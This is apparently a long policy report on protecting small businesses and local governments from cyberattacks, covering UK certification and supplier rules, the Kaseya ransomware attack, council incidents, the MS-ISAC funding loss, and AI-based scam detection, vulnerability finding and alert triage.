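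The government now wants large companies to ask their suppliers for the certificate, and more than 230 organisations have signed its voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. Muncaster writes that signatories must demand the certificate throughout their supply chains, but CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) describes a looser commitment to take "a risk-based approach" to requiring it. CyberSmart was among the first to sign, so its version is probably more accurate. Under that version, a company could reasonably decide that a supplier such as a tiler needs no certificate.

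Price is now less of a barrier to Cyber Essentials certification. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount on 3 November, which cuts the fee for small and medium businesses to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. The full price is therefore £320 to £500. According to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026), the discount is for a first certificate, so renewing in the second year will cost four times as much, which is likely to discourage owners from keeping their certification.

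Some suppliers of pledge signatories can get their first certificate free, with help from an adviser. The grant of up to £7 million would cover about 22,000 certificates at the lowest full price, but far fewer once the advisers are paid. The adviser's help may matter more than the waived fee. Kirbys, a Yorkshire law firm in the evaluation, needed its IT contractor to explain some of the technical language.

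The DCMS announcement also says that a significant attack costs a British organisation £195,000 on average. Multiplying that figure by a small firm's chance of any attack would overstate its expected loss, because the average covers only significant attacks and most attacks cost small firms far less.

### Testing the claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

Insurance data showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim do not prove the scheme's value. A UK government minister cited the data in a 2024 speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary and said of its value, "we can now prove that it does".

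According to the NCSC, the figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80%. Pye Tait Consulting says the comparison is between certified and uncertified organisations with the same policy. The published accounts do not report the number of claims or any adjustment for organisation size or industry.

Firms that apply for a certificate are probably more careful than those that do not. Suppose that certification has no effect, that careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 policies a year, and that careless firms make 10. If every certified firm is careful but only a tenth of the others are, the uncertified group makes 9.1 claims per 1,000 policies (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10). The certified group then makes 89% fewer claims, so the difference in who applies could alone produce nearly the whole figure.

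Free insurance may also lower the number of claims. A firm that received its policy with a certificate is more likely to forget about the policy than a firm that paid for cover. If half the certified firms forgot, a true reduction of 84% would look like 92%. The free policy pays at most £25,000, so a firm with a larger policy elsewhere would probably claim on that one.

Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation, which DSIT commissioned, has similar limits, and the consultants acknowledge most of them. They surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The holders received the survey mainly through the companies that sell certification, some of which may not have passed it on. The consultants reached most of the others by phone, and 6% of those contacted agreed to take part. They did not match similar organisations across the two groups, and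 they did not try to measure how many attacks succeeded, because organisations rarely suffer serious attacks and may not report them.

The evaluation mostly measures opinions. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But when holders rated how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If these ratings are accurate, certification changed very little. The consultants point out that people tend to overestimate what they would have done unprompted, but the 82% figure also relies on the holders' own judgement. Holders were also more worried about attacks than non-holders (5.8 out of 10 against 3.7). The consultants attribute this to greater awareness, but worried firms may be more likely to apply.

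The evidence for the controls themselves is better. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues, cited in the evaluation, examined 200 software flaws reachable from the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. A later study by the same team looked at 20 small and medium firms and found that the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 flaws and partly with another 29%. These results assume that a firm applies the controls, and they concern software flaws, so they are little guide to what happens when a bookkeeper approves a false login.

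The interviews suggest that certification helps organisations find problems they would otherwise miss. One large company learned that 500 to 600 of its machines were near the end of their supported life, and said nobody would have been watching them otherwise. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, already met about 90% of the basic requirements, but the external test for Cyber Essentials Plus found faults the company had missed when it answered the questionnaire. The external test seems to be more useful than the questionnaire, but only a third of certificate holders go on to take it.

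The new grant would allow a much better test at little extra cost. If signatories nominate more suppliers than the £7 million can pay for, the government could draw lots for the first places and, a year later, compare incidents at the suppliers that got them with incidents at those that didn't.

### Duties on suppliers

**Default passwords.** The Mirai malware spread among cameras and routers by trying about 60 common factory logins. Since 29 April 2024, British law has required makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet to give each device its own password or have the buyer set one. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates.

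The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law and can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Buyers don't have to do anything, so the protection should be active on nearly all new devices, but older devices remain a gap. If people replace a router or camera every eight years, about a third of those in use in December 2026 date from after the ban. The law also sets no minimum update period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one. It doesn't cover most laptops and desktop computers.

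**The EU Cyber Resilience Act.** This regulation covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users. *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today* (Marrs, 2026) asks whether businesses can report a cyberattack within 24 hours. This duty does not apply to most small firms, because it falls on manufacturers.

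From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must provide security updates for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Updates must install automatically where that suits the product, unless the user opts out. This would make automatic updating, which worked well for Chrome, a legal minimum. British buyers will probably benefit too, because few manufacturers will make a less secure version for one country.

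**The UK bill on IT providers.** A managed service provider can usually log in to all its customers' systems, so one break-in can reach hundreds of firms. In 2024 attackers reached the payroll records of about 270,000 members and veterans of the British armed forces through a contractor. According to the UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make medium and large providers register with the Information Commission (the data protection regulator), take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents.

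The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will take up the bill again on 7 December. Even after the bill passes, the duties on providers will need further regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government added an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen.

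The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would exempt small and micro managed service providers unless the government designates them as critical. Government figures cited in CyberSmart's *The latest updates on the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) put the number of providers in Britain at 11,492, of which about 3,200 are small and 6,600 micro, so the exemption would cover about 85% of them. The share of customers left out must be lower, because larger providers have more customers each, but a six-person tile company may well use a local provider with four staff.

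A provider covered by the bill would have 24 hours to send regulators a first notice of an incident and 72 hours to send a full report. It would have to tell the customers likely to be affected only after the full report, which could be three days after it noticed the intruder. A ransomware gang could complete an attack in that time. Customers may also mistake the warning for phishing. Business Quarter cites a survey for the email company Exclaimer in which 46% of British adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine.

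The duties also apply to the systems a provider relies on to deliver its service. They would not clearly require the provider to turn on MFA for the tile company's own mailbox.

### Enforcement and compliance on paper

An organisation can satisfy a rule on paper without becoming safer. This risk is greatest when the only evidence is the organisation's own statement, as in the Travelers case. Even a demanding certificate can leave gaps. The Pye Tait survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

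Mellafe argues that regulation works only when it sets technical requirements that outsiders can check. In Chile, where a framework law took effect in January 2025, 16 of the 915 organisations designated as vital published a working contact for reporting security flaws. The other 899 did not necessarily break the law, because the government had designated them only in December 2025 and had not ordered them to publish a contact. Still, Mellafe's argument fits the American order on federal email, which succeeded partly because officials could scan every domain themselves.

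It is easier for regulators to check suppliers than to check the businesses they supply. An inspector can buy a camera and check its password, and one test covers every unit of that model. Staff who could visit 1,000 of Britain's 1.42 million businesses in a year could instead visit nearly all of the 900 to 1,100 providers that CyberSmart estimates the bill would newly regulate. Inspecting a provider properly takes longer, but even if it took ten times as long, each provider would be visited about once a decade.

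Suppliers can also spread the cost of security across their customers, whereas organisations that protect themselves each pay separately. If every British business spent £117 on MFA, the total for the first year would be about £166 million, most of it in staff time. A manufacturer that spends £2 million on improving a router and sells a million of them adds £2 to the cost of each. Regulation still burdens suppliers, especially those that sell in several markets. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, describes security chiefs dealing with overlapping British and European rules. A small software company has fewer customers over whom to spread the work of complying and may leave the market.

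### Whether to regulate users or suppliers

Supporters of regulating suppliers argue that duties should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) called for shifting the burden of cybersecurity away from individuals, small businesses and local governments, and for making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. The United States had not passed such a liability law when that administration left office in 2025.

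Software companies oppose liability partly because they do not control how customers use their products. A supplier can ship a secure mail service, and the customer can still give three people one password or leave a former employee's account open. Companies also warn that liability would raise prices and discourage volunteers who write free software. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses the concern about volunteers by exempting free software that nobody sells commercially. There is also a moral argument for regulating the firms that use software, since careless firms impose losses on their customers. A rule limited to suppliers would not change those firms' incentive to be careful.

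The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because manufacturers and owners control different decisions. The manufacturer chooses the factory password and whether updates install automatically, and an owner with no security staff cannot reliably correct a bad choice. Only the owner can require the bookkeeper to phone for confirmation before paying a new account, and an inspector is unlikely to see whether this happens.

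MFA depends on both the provider and the owner, because a mail provider can turn it on and an owner can turn it off again. New York's rules for small financial firms are a good model for the owner's part, since they drop most of the paperwork but still require MFA where a thief would try first. However, those firms already need a licence, so the regulator knows who they are and can take the licence away. A tile company has no such regulator. For firms like it, requiring mail and cloud providers to turn MFA on by default would reach more mailboxes than requiring owners to use it, and a regulator could check compliance by opening a trial account.

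## Outside providers and shared public services, including for local governments

A mail provider can turn on MFA for the tile company, but it can't replace the owner's old firewall or delete the account of a tiler who left last year. Small firms increasingly pay another company to do these jobs. In DSIT's survey, 44% of micro businesses had an outside security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. Councils and schools hire the same kinds of companies, and some can also use free or subsidised public services.

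### What a provider does and what it leaves undone

A managed service provider runs its customers' computers remotely. It installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine, and the agent takes instructions from a central management server. From one screen, a technician can update every customer's laptops, check that last night's backup ran, or take control of a bookkeeper's computer when her printer fails. This helps most with upkeep, because someone is now responsible for noticing when a backup fails.

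At £40 per user a month, an ordinary British price, the six-person tile company would pay a provider £2,880 a year. On the earlier figures, a 2% yearly chance of losing £4,000, even perfect security would save it only £80 a year on average. Owners of firms this small therefore usually hire a provider to keep their computers working, rarely for security alone, and how much security they get depends on the contract.

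A cheap IT support contract usually covers updates and antivirus software but not overnight monitoring for intruders, which is sold as managed detection and response and costs extra. The contract may also exclude the website, staff phones and home laptops. The provider won't know that an employee has left unless the owner tells it, and it can't phone a supplier to confirm new bank details before the bookkeeper pays.

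Providers don't always insist on MFA. 44% of micro businesses have a provider, but only 43% require MFA, and some of those have no provider, so many providers' customers must lack it. An owner can check without technical knowledge by asking the provider for a monthly list of accounts without MFA and the date when somebody last restored a file from the backup.

### The Kaseya attack

A provider's access to its customers is also what makes it worth attacking. Kaseya, an American company, sells providers a management server called VSA. On Friday 2 July 2021, as American offices emptied for the Independence Day weekend, a ransomware gang called REvil attacked through it:

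1. The gang looked for VSA servers that providers ran themselves and that anyone on the internet could reach.
2. Flaws in the software let it in without a valid password.
3. It told each server to send the agents a fake update.
4. The agents had full control of the customers' computers, so the update could switch off Microsoft's antivirus program and encrypt the files.

Dutch researchers had reported the main flaw to Kaseya in April, and the company was still working on the fix when the attack came. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached about 60 providers and, through them, between 800 and 1,500 other businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its 800 or so shops because a supplier of its tills used VSA. REvil demanded $70 million for a master key. Kaseya obtained one nearly three weeks after the attack, too late to help firms that had already rebuilt their systems.

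According to Kaseya, its customers looked after 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses, so the gang hit between 0.08% and 0.19% of them. If such an attack happened every year, a provider that prevented a tenth of the tile company's ordinary 2% risk would roughly offset the added risk. But losing every file costs more than an ordinary incident, and if it cost five times as much, the provider would have to prevent almost half of the ordinary risk. A competent provider that turns on MFA and installs updates could do that, but a careless one could leave its customers worse off.

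The comparison also leaves out the difficulty of recovering when many customers lose their systems at once. A provider with 40 customers can rebuild one customer's systems in a few days, but if all 40 lose their files on the same evening, the last may wait weeks.

A customer's best protection is a backup that nobody can delete with the provider's login, because it works whatever flaw the attackers use. Providers can reduce the risk by keeping the management server off the open internet and requiring MFA for technicians, though MFA would not have stopped REvil. In 2022 the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised customers to limit a provider's accounts to what its work requires and to state in the contract who is responsible for what. Britain's planned law on providers would exempt most small ones, so their customers will have to check these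 protections themselves.

### Why local governments are easy to hurt

REvil had used the same approach against towns two years earlier, when it hit 22 local governments in Texas through one provider. A small council has a small firm's IT budget, but it pays benefits, runs elections and may supply water. It can't close for a fortnight, which gives an extortionist leverage. Security costs also compete with water, rubbish collection and emergency services, according to John Matelski of the US National Association of Counties (NACo), quoted in Cybersecurity Dive.

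John Israel, Minnesota's chief information officer, adds that governments connect their systems to many contractors and have to stay open to the public. Many also publish their contracts and payments, so a fraudster can learn which builder a council pays and how much. Old software stays in use because tax and planning records are hard to move. Elected members decide the budget, and a councillor who votes for new servers over road repairs has no visible result to show voters, even if the servers work well.

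In November 2023, on the 7th, a ransomware attack hit Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for about 26,000 people in the Western Isles, off north-west Scotland. The attackers encrypted all its servers and many of its backups. The Accounts Commission's *The 2023/24 audit of Comhairle nan Eilean Siar* (2025) shows how much the damage depended on where each service kept its systems.

| Service | Where its systems ran | What happened |
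|---|---|---|
| Finance | Council's own servers | No working ledger for 11 months |
| Benefits | Council's own servers | Staff re-entered records by hand |
| Social care | Mostly cloud | Little disruption apart from the phones |
| Schools | Separate network | Little disruption apart from the phones and a short loss of access to pupil records |
| Email | Microsoft 365 | Kept working |

This is unusually good evidence for hosted services and separate networks, because the attack and the organisation were the same and only the arrangement of the systems differed. But the attack was on the council's own servers, and a break-in at a cloud supplier might have reversed the pattern.

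Council staff paid November's wages from October's figures and paid benefits from old records, accepting that some payments would be too high. The council reported in April 2025 that every affected system was working again, but some services were still rebuilding their data almost two years after the attack. Its auditor could not give an opinion on the 2023/24 accounts because too many records had disappeared.

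Direct costs came to about £0.95 million, or £37 per resident, of which the Scottish Government paid £0.25 million. About £0.3 million is a recurring cost of improving the council's systems, some of which it might have needed to do anyway. The total excludes staff time, which was probably a large cost. Auditors had found weaknesses in the council's infrastructure, preparation and staffing in 2021/22, and the council had still not carried out some key recommendations by November 2025. The Western Isles did have an IT team, unlike many small towns.

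Criminals launched a cyberattack on Winona County, Minnesota, on 22 January 2026, and different criminals attacked it on 7 April. Both times, some offices went back to pen and paper. Castle Work (2026) reports in *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again* that the county paid the first group $128,539 to restore services and protect residents' data. Insurance covered about $50,000, and local taxpayers paid the rest.

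MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026) reports that costs other than the ransom were $196,740 for the January attack and close to $300,000 for the April attack. In December the state agreed to cover 75% of these costs. Altogether the attacks cost about $615,000, of which the state will pay about $365,000, the insurer $50,000 and the county $200,000. The aid spares residents a large tax bill, but it came more than ten months after the first attack, too late to help prevent the second.

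Attackers also choose days when offices are empty. *Lessons learned from recent SD cyberattacks* (Pfankuch, 2026) reports that hackers broke into the systems of Pennington County, South Dakota, on 4 July 2026, and that people were queuing for in-person services at the treasurer's office on 28 July. A county whose technicians work only on weekdays has nobody to spot an intruder on a public holiday. Few small governments can afford their own night shift, which is the main argument for sharing one.

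### Britain's filter and takedown service

Britain's NCSC runs Protective DNS, a free filter for public bodies. When a town clerk clicks a link, her computer looks up the site's address on a DNS server. The NCSC's server checks the site's name against a list of harmful sites and refuses to give the address if the name is listed, so a fake login page on the list won't load. The filter can also stop malicious software already on her computer from communicating with the criminals who control it.

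In 2019 the service handled about 142 billion lookups and blocked about 80 million. One infected computer may look up the same address thousands of times, so the number of blocked lookups is not the number of attacks stopped. The filter misses sites that criminals set up only an hour earlier and fraudulent messages sent from a real mailbox. A public body has to register and change a network setting to use the service, and a business such as a tile company is not eligible. A household or small firm can get similar filtering by setting its router to use a free public service such as Quad9.

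The NCSC's takedown service protects people without requiring them to do anything. A contractor finds false sites and asks their hosting companies to remove them. *Active Cyber Defence: One Year On* (Levy, 2018) reported that the median life of a site posing as the British government fell from 42 hours to 10. Speed matters because criminals send their messages in a burst. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found an average of 21 hours between a phishing campaign's first and last victim. Removal would therefore come too late for nearly all victims after 42 hours, and still too late for many after 10.

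The NCSC's takedown service removed about 700,000 scam campaigns in 2020 and 2.7 million in 2021. Most of the increase came from covering more kinds of scam, such as false celebrity endorsements, so the totals are weak evidence of whether fraud rose or fell. Under a newer scheme, Share and Defend, the agency passes lists of harmful sites to internet providers, which block them for their customers, including people who have never heard of the scheme.

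### How the American sharing centre lost its funding

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, offered American states and local governments more than Britain's filter does. Members received a security team on duty day and night, help after an attack, and warnings based on recent incidents at other members. They could also use a filter like the NCSC's and network sensors called Albert. Federal funding made all these services free to members.

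In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, according to NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* lists the sensors, the filter and security advisories among the services that federal money still supported until 30 September 2025, when the remaining funding ended. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running and began to charge for membership. The lowest fee, for governments with budgets under $25 million, is $1,495 a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

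When federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members. Eight months later, membership had fallen 70% to 5,618. Of the remaining members, 2,895 were local bodies in 15 states that paid for everyone within their borders. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost their shared view of threats. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the price, and Colorado and Michigan also withdrew. By November 2026, the number of states with statewide membership had risen to 16.

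Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes a free first year of MS-ISAC membership for governments with budgets under $25 million that cannot pay, and a free programme, MS-ISAC Connect, that gives any government access to events and the centre's data. But only 254 of the 1,592 members in the lowest price tier were receiving a free or discounted membership.

The fall in membership probably overstates the immediate loss of protection. The centre still received data from about 400,000 computers and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Even if every sensor belonged to a different member, no more than about 6% of the original members had one. Many of the members that left had evidently installed little. Protection could still fall further, because the centre had been serving thousands of non-paying members and had only just begun removing them, starting with those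 that used it least.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the governments that left suffered more attacks afterwards. A researcher could use their different reasons for leaving to help find out. Kentucky judged its own programmes good enough, so its towns may be better protected than most. Washington left because of its finances, so it would be fairer to compare its towns with those in states that stayed, provided the researcher excludes towns that joined by themselves.

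### Grants and the rules for spending them

Under a 2021 law, the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program offered $1 billion over four years, and states had to direct 80% of the money to local services. By August 2024 the government had awarded about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects, according to GAO. Recipients liked the programme but worried about paying for the projects once it ended.

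Tennessee reported the most concrete results. In Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program's renewal* (2026), a state official said that $21 million had secured almost 90,000 local government devices and trained more than 21,000 staff. That is at most about $233 a device, but "secured" refers to what the state installed, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks were stopped.

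The original term of the US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program ended in September 2025. Congress extended the programme's legal authority for another year but has not renewed it. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that the House approved a bill to fund it until 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. State officials were still asking for renewal in November 2026, citing faster AI-powered attacks, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

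Towns that wanted to rejoin MS-ISAC with leftover grant money faced restrictions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, at first banned spending them on the centre's services. In July 2026 it allowed individual services but not membership fees that bundle several together, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security announces in an undated press release, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grants can now also pay for membership, so FEMA may have changed its position again.

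CISA offered advisers and free tools in place of the centre, but the Trump administration has also cut CISA's staff. States are filling part of the gap. Arizona started a $10 million programme of free basic services for local and tribal governments that lack money, according to GovEvents' *Exploring the State of State and Local Cyber Resources*. Texas pays universities to run regional security centres, where supervised students watch local governments' networks. A Texas state team also helped the 22 local governments that REvil attacked in 2019, and all of them moved from emergency response to recovery within about a week.

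### Clinics and volunteers

At a university cybersecurity clinic, supervised students spend a term with a charity, small town or health clinic. They list its systems, look for the worst gaps and write a short plan. This suits an organisation that doesn't know where to start, and the students gain experience. But the students leave when term ends, and the organisation often still needs somebody to carry out the plan. Cybersecurity clinics also reach few organisations. If 50 of them each helped ten a year, they would reach 500, while the United States has about 90,000 local governments.

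Volunteer corps usually help after an attack. Michigan founded one in 2013 but let it respond only when the governor had declared an emergency, until a 2017 law relaxed that condition. Volunteers need legal cover, and a town has to trust them with its administrator passwords. In 2024 organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON recruited about 350 volunteers to protect small water companies but started with only a handful of them. Finding skilled people seems easier than getting towns and utilities to accept them. Minnesota avoided some of these difficulties in Winona by using its National Guard, which already had legal authority and a chain of command.

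### Services that need sign-up and services that don't

| Service | What the protected organisation must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown of false sites (UK) | Nothing | Anyone who would have visited the site |
| Blocking by internet providers (UK) | Nothing | Customers of the providers that take part |
| Protective DNS (UK) | Register and change a setting | Public bodies that do both |
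| MS-ISAC (US) | Join, usually pay, and install the tools | 5,618 members eight months after federal funding ended |
| University clinic | Apply and carry out the plan | A few hundred organisations a year, on the estimate above |

Price doesn't fully explain why so few organisations sign up. After two decades of free membership, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, equal to about a fifth of the number of local governments in America, though some members were hospitals and state agencies. Under statewide membership, towns pay no fee but still have to go through the process of joining. In February, Texas and California were among the states that had joined or were about to. Those two states have about 10,000 local governments, yet the 15 states with statewide membership had brought in only 2,895 local organisations in total.

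Services that need no sign-up reach more organisations and are more often put to use, but they can do only so much from outside. A takedown team cannot see an intruder on a county's server or rebuild a council's ledger. A state could combine automatic coverage with inside help by enrolling every town, with a right to refuse, and sending a technician to switch on the filter and monitoring. The technician's visit would be the expensive part, but without it many towns would be enrolled without using the services.

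## AI-based defences and who can use them

A technician's visit is expensive, so small organisations would gain a great deal if software could do the technician's job. Some AI defences already protect people without their having to do anything, because a phone maker, mail provider or software company runs them. Others produce alerts, lists of flaws or repaired code, and nobody at the tile company can understand these and decide what to do.

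### Scam warnings and filters

Google's Scam Detection uses a small AI model on the phone to monitor suspicious calls and warns the user if the caller talks the way fraudsters do. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the phone does all the processing itself, keeps no recording and never monitors calls with the user's contacts. The feature works on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States.

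According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the feature stays off until the user turns it on. Google reasonably wants to leave people in control of a feature that listens to their calls. But the father would have needed a suitable phone and would have had to find the setting before the fraudster rang. People who do that are probably already warier than most.

Another warning needs no set-up. Google (2025) announced a pilot of it with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. If customers open their bank's app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown person, the phone warns them and lets them end the call and the screen sharing with one tap. This would have helped the father only if the adviser had asked to see his screen.

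AI recognises most written scams. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), generative AI identified 927 of 1,026 examples, or 90%. It caught 120 of 121 false delivery notices and 83 of 84 false invoices, but only 67 of 92 fake online shops. The 90% figure does not account for false alarms. Suppose a household receives 500 honest messages and 5 scams a month, and a detector catches 90% of the scams but also flags 2% of the honest messages. On average, it will give 10 false warnings and 4.5 correct ones each month, and the household will probably soon stop reading them.

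Scam messages that only ask for a reply are harder to detect. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) collected more than five years of scam texts that people posted on Reddit. VirusTotal, a widely used checking service, and several language models consistently missed reply-based scams more often than other kinds. A text such as "Is this still your number?" contains no link to check, and the scammer makes no false claim until the victim answers.

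Research on calls is at an earlier stage. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a program that could make useful predictions before a call had ended, but the English test calls were scripts read by synthetic voices, and the program ran on server hardware, not on phones. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that people who received updated warnings throughout a call, with predictions of what the caller would say next, stayed more suspicious than those who received a single alert. But the researchers had told all the participants that the call might be fraudulent, so they were on their guard from the start, unlike most real victims.

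Some apps check a message that the user submits, which helps only people who already suspect something. KSL's *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps. Here's what actually worked* reports a test by the American broadcaster's journalists in which one of the four apps flagged a phishing email. A test with a single email is weak evidence, but better evidence is scarce. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives has reviewed scam detectors from McAfee and Trend Micro, but each maker commissioned the review of its own product, according to the laboratory's list of *Single Product Tests and Reviews*.

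Independent laboratories do compare protection against malicious apps. AV-TEST tested 11 Android security apps from July to December 2025, and Google's Play Protect worked well but came last. It probably still protects more people than any of the other ten, because it comes with the phone.

Email filters also need no action from the user, because the mail provider runs them before a message reaches the mailbox. Older filters look mainly at the sender, the links and the attachments. A language model can also consider what the message asks for, such as a payment to a new account. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the best model recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. A false invoice sent from the bookkeeper's real mailbox is much harder to detect, since the address is genuine and the thief can copy the wording of an old invoice. No one seems to have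 independently measured how much fraud such filters prevent at small firms.

Banks can also use AI to protect their customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a thief who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model helped the bank detect and stop the payment. This is a single case reported by the company that sells the model, but the tile company's customer faces the same kind of fraud.

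### From a flaw that AI finds to a small firm's laptop

AI can also find flaws in widely used software before criminals do. The fix reaches a small firm in several steps:

1. A model reads the program's code and picks out a place where it might fail.
2. It writes an input that makes the program fail there, which shows that the flaw is real.
3. Another model or a person checks the result and removes duplicates.
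4. A programmer writes a fix, or approves one that a model has written.
5. The supplier sends out the fix in an update, and the customer's computer installs it.

Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, uses several AI models for the early steps. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that it found 16 flaws in Windows, most of which an attacker could reach over a network. Microsoft (2026) announced the flaws in May and fixed them in that month's update. At the tile company, a laptop that updates itself received the fixes within days, and the bookkeeper had to do no more than restart it. Firefox users benefited in the same way. Anthropic reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in one version with the help of Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as an older model had found two versions earlier.

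Fixes to open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, take longer to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, that would have let a criminal create a fake bank website with a valid-looking certificate. The project has fixed it, but the maker of each router or camera that uses wolfSSL still has to include the corrected version in its own update. If the tile company's old firewall contains such a component and its maker has ended support, the firewall won't get the fix.

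Open-source projects can struggle to patch flaws as quickly as AI finds them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations its Mythos Preview model and scanning open-source projects itself. By May, outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. But the projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some maintainers, who look after the projects' code, asked the company to slow down.

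VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 37,966 findings as of 2 November, of which Anthropic's public list marked 217 as fixed. Comparing those two totals is unfair to the project, since most findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Figures in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) show that maintainers had received about 5,100 of the findings on the public list, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, so they had fixed about 4%. The list also misses some fixes. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which would put the share nearer 9%.

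Too few people are available to check and repair the vulnerabilities that AI finds. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 unconfirmed findings, of which the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000. The company therefore started OSS Scanner, which skips human review and sends reports directly to projects that ask for them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 of 97 serious findings in a test of an early version met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong.

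The maintainers of curl, a free program for moving data that many other products contain, had a different experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reviewed the scanner's 45 reports on curl in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team accepted five as security flaws, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about. The two results can both be right, because the scanner rated all 97 findings as serious but 44 of curl's 45 as low. Stenberg's team has also searched its code for years and recently adopted a stricter definition of a flaw.

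Good security reports also take maintainers time to handle. An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes a widely used encryption component, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better. But in May, Stenberg was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October to let its volunteers rest.

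Maintainers seem to make more progress when bug reports have already been checked and include a fix. The security company Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 possible bugs in 70 projects, which had accepted 466 fixes, equal to 23% of the reports (*Issues found*). In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, reviewers cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). For now, small firms probably benefit most when AI finds flaws in products such as Windows and Firefox, whose makers pay people to fix them.

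### One alert at a firm with no technician

Other AI tools watch an organisation's own systems. Suppose the tile company pays for a monitoring service in which an AI agent sorts the alerts, and on a Friday evening this happens:

1. The mail service records a login to the bookkeeper's mailbox from Lisbon. A minute later, somebody creates a rule that moves every message containing the word "invoice" to a folder she never opens.
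2. The monitoring program raises an alert, because thieves who take over a mailbox often do both.
3. The agent looks for more evidence. The bookkeeper has never logged in from Portugal, the device is new, and the login used an existing session, so nobody had to enter a password or a code.
4. The agent concludes that somebody has probably stolen the session. It recommends revoking all sessions, deleting the rule and reviewing which applications have access to the mailbox.
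5. It sends this to the owner's phone with two buttons, "contain" and "dismiss".

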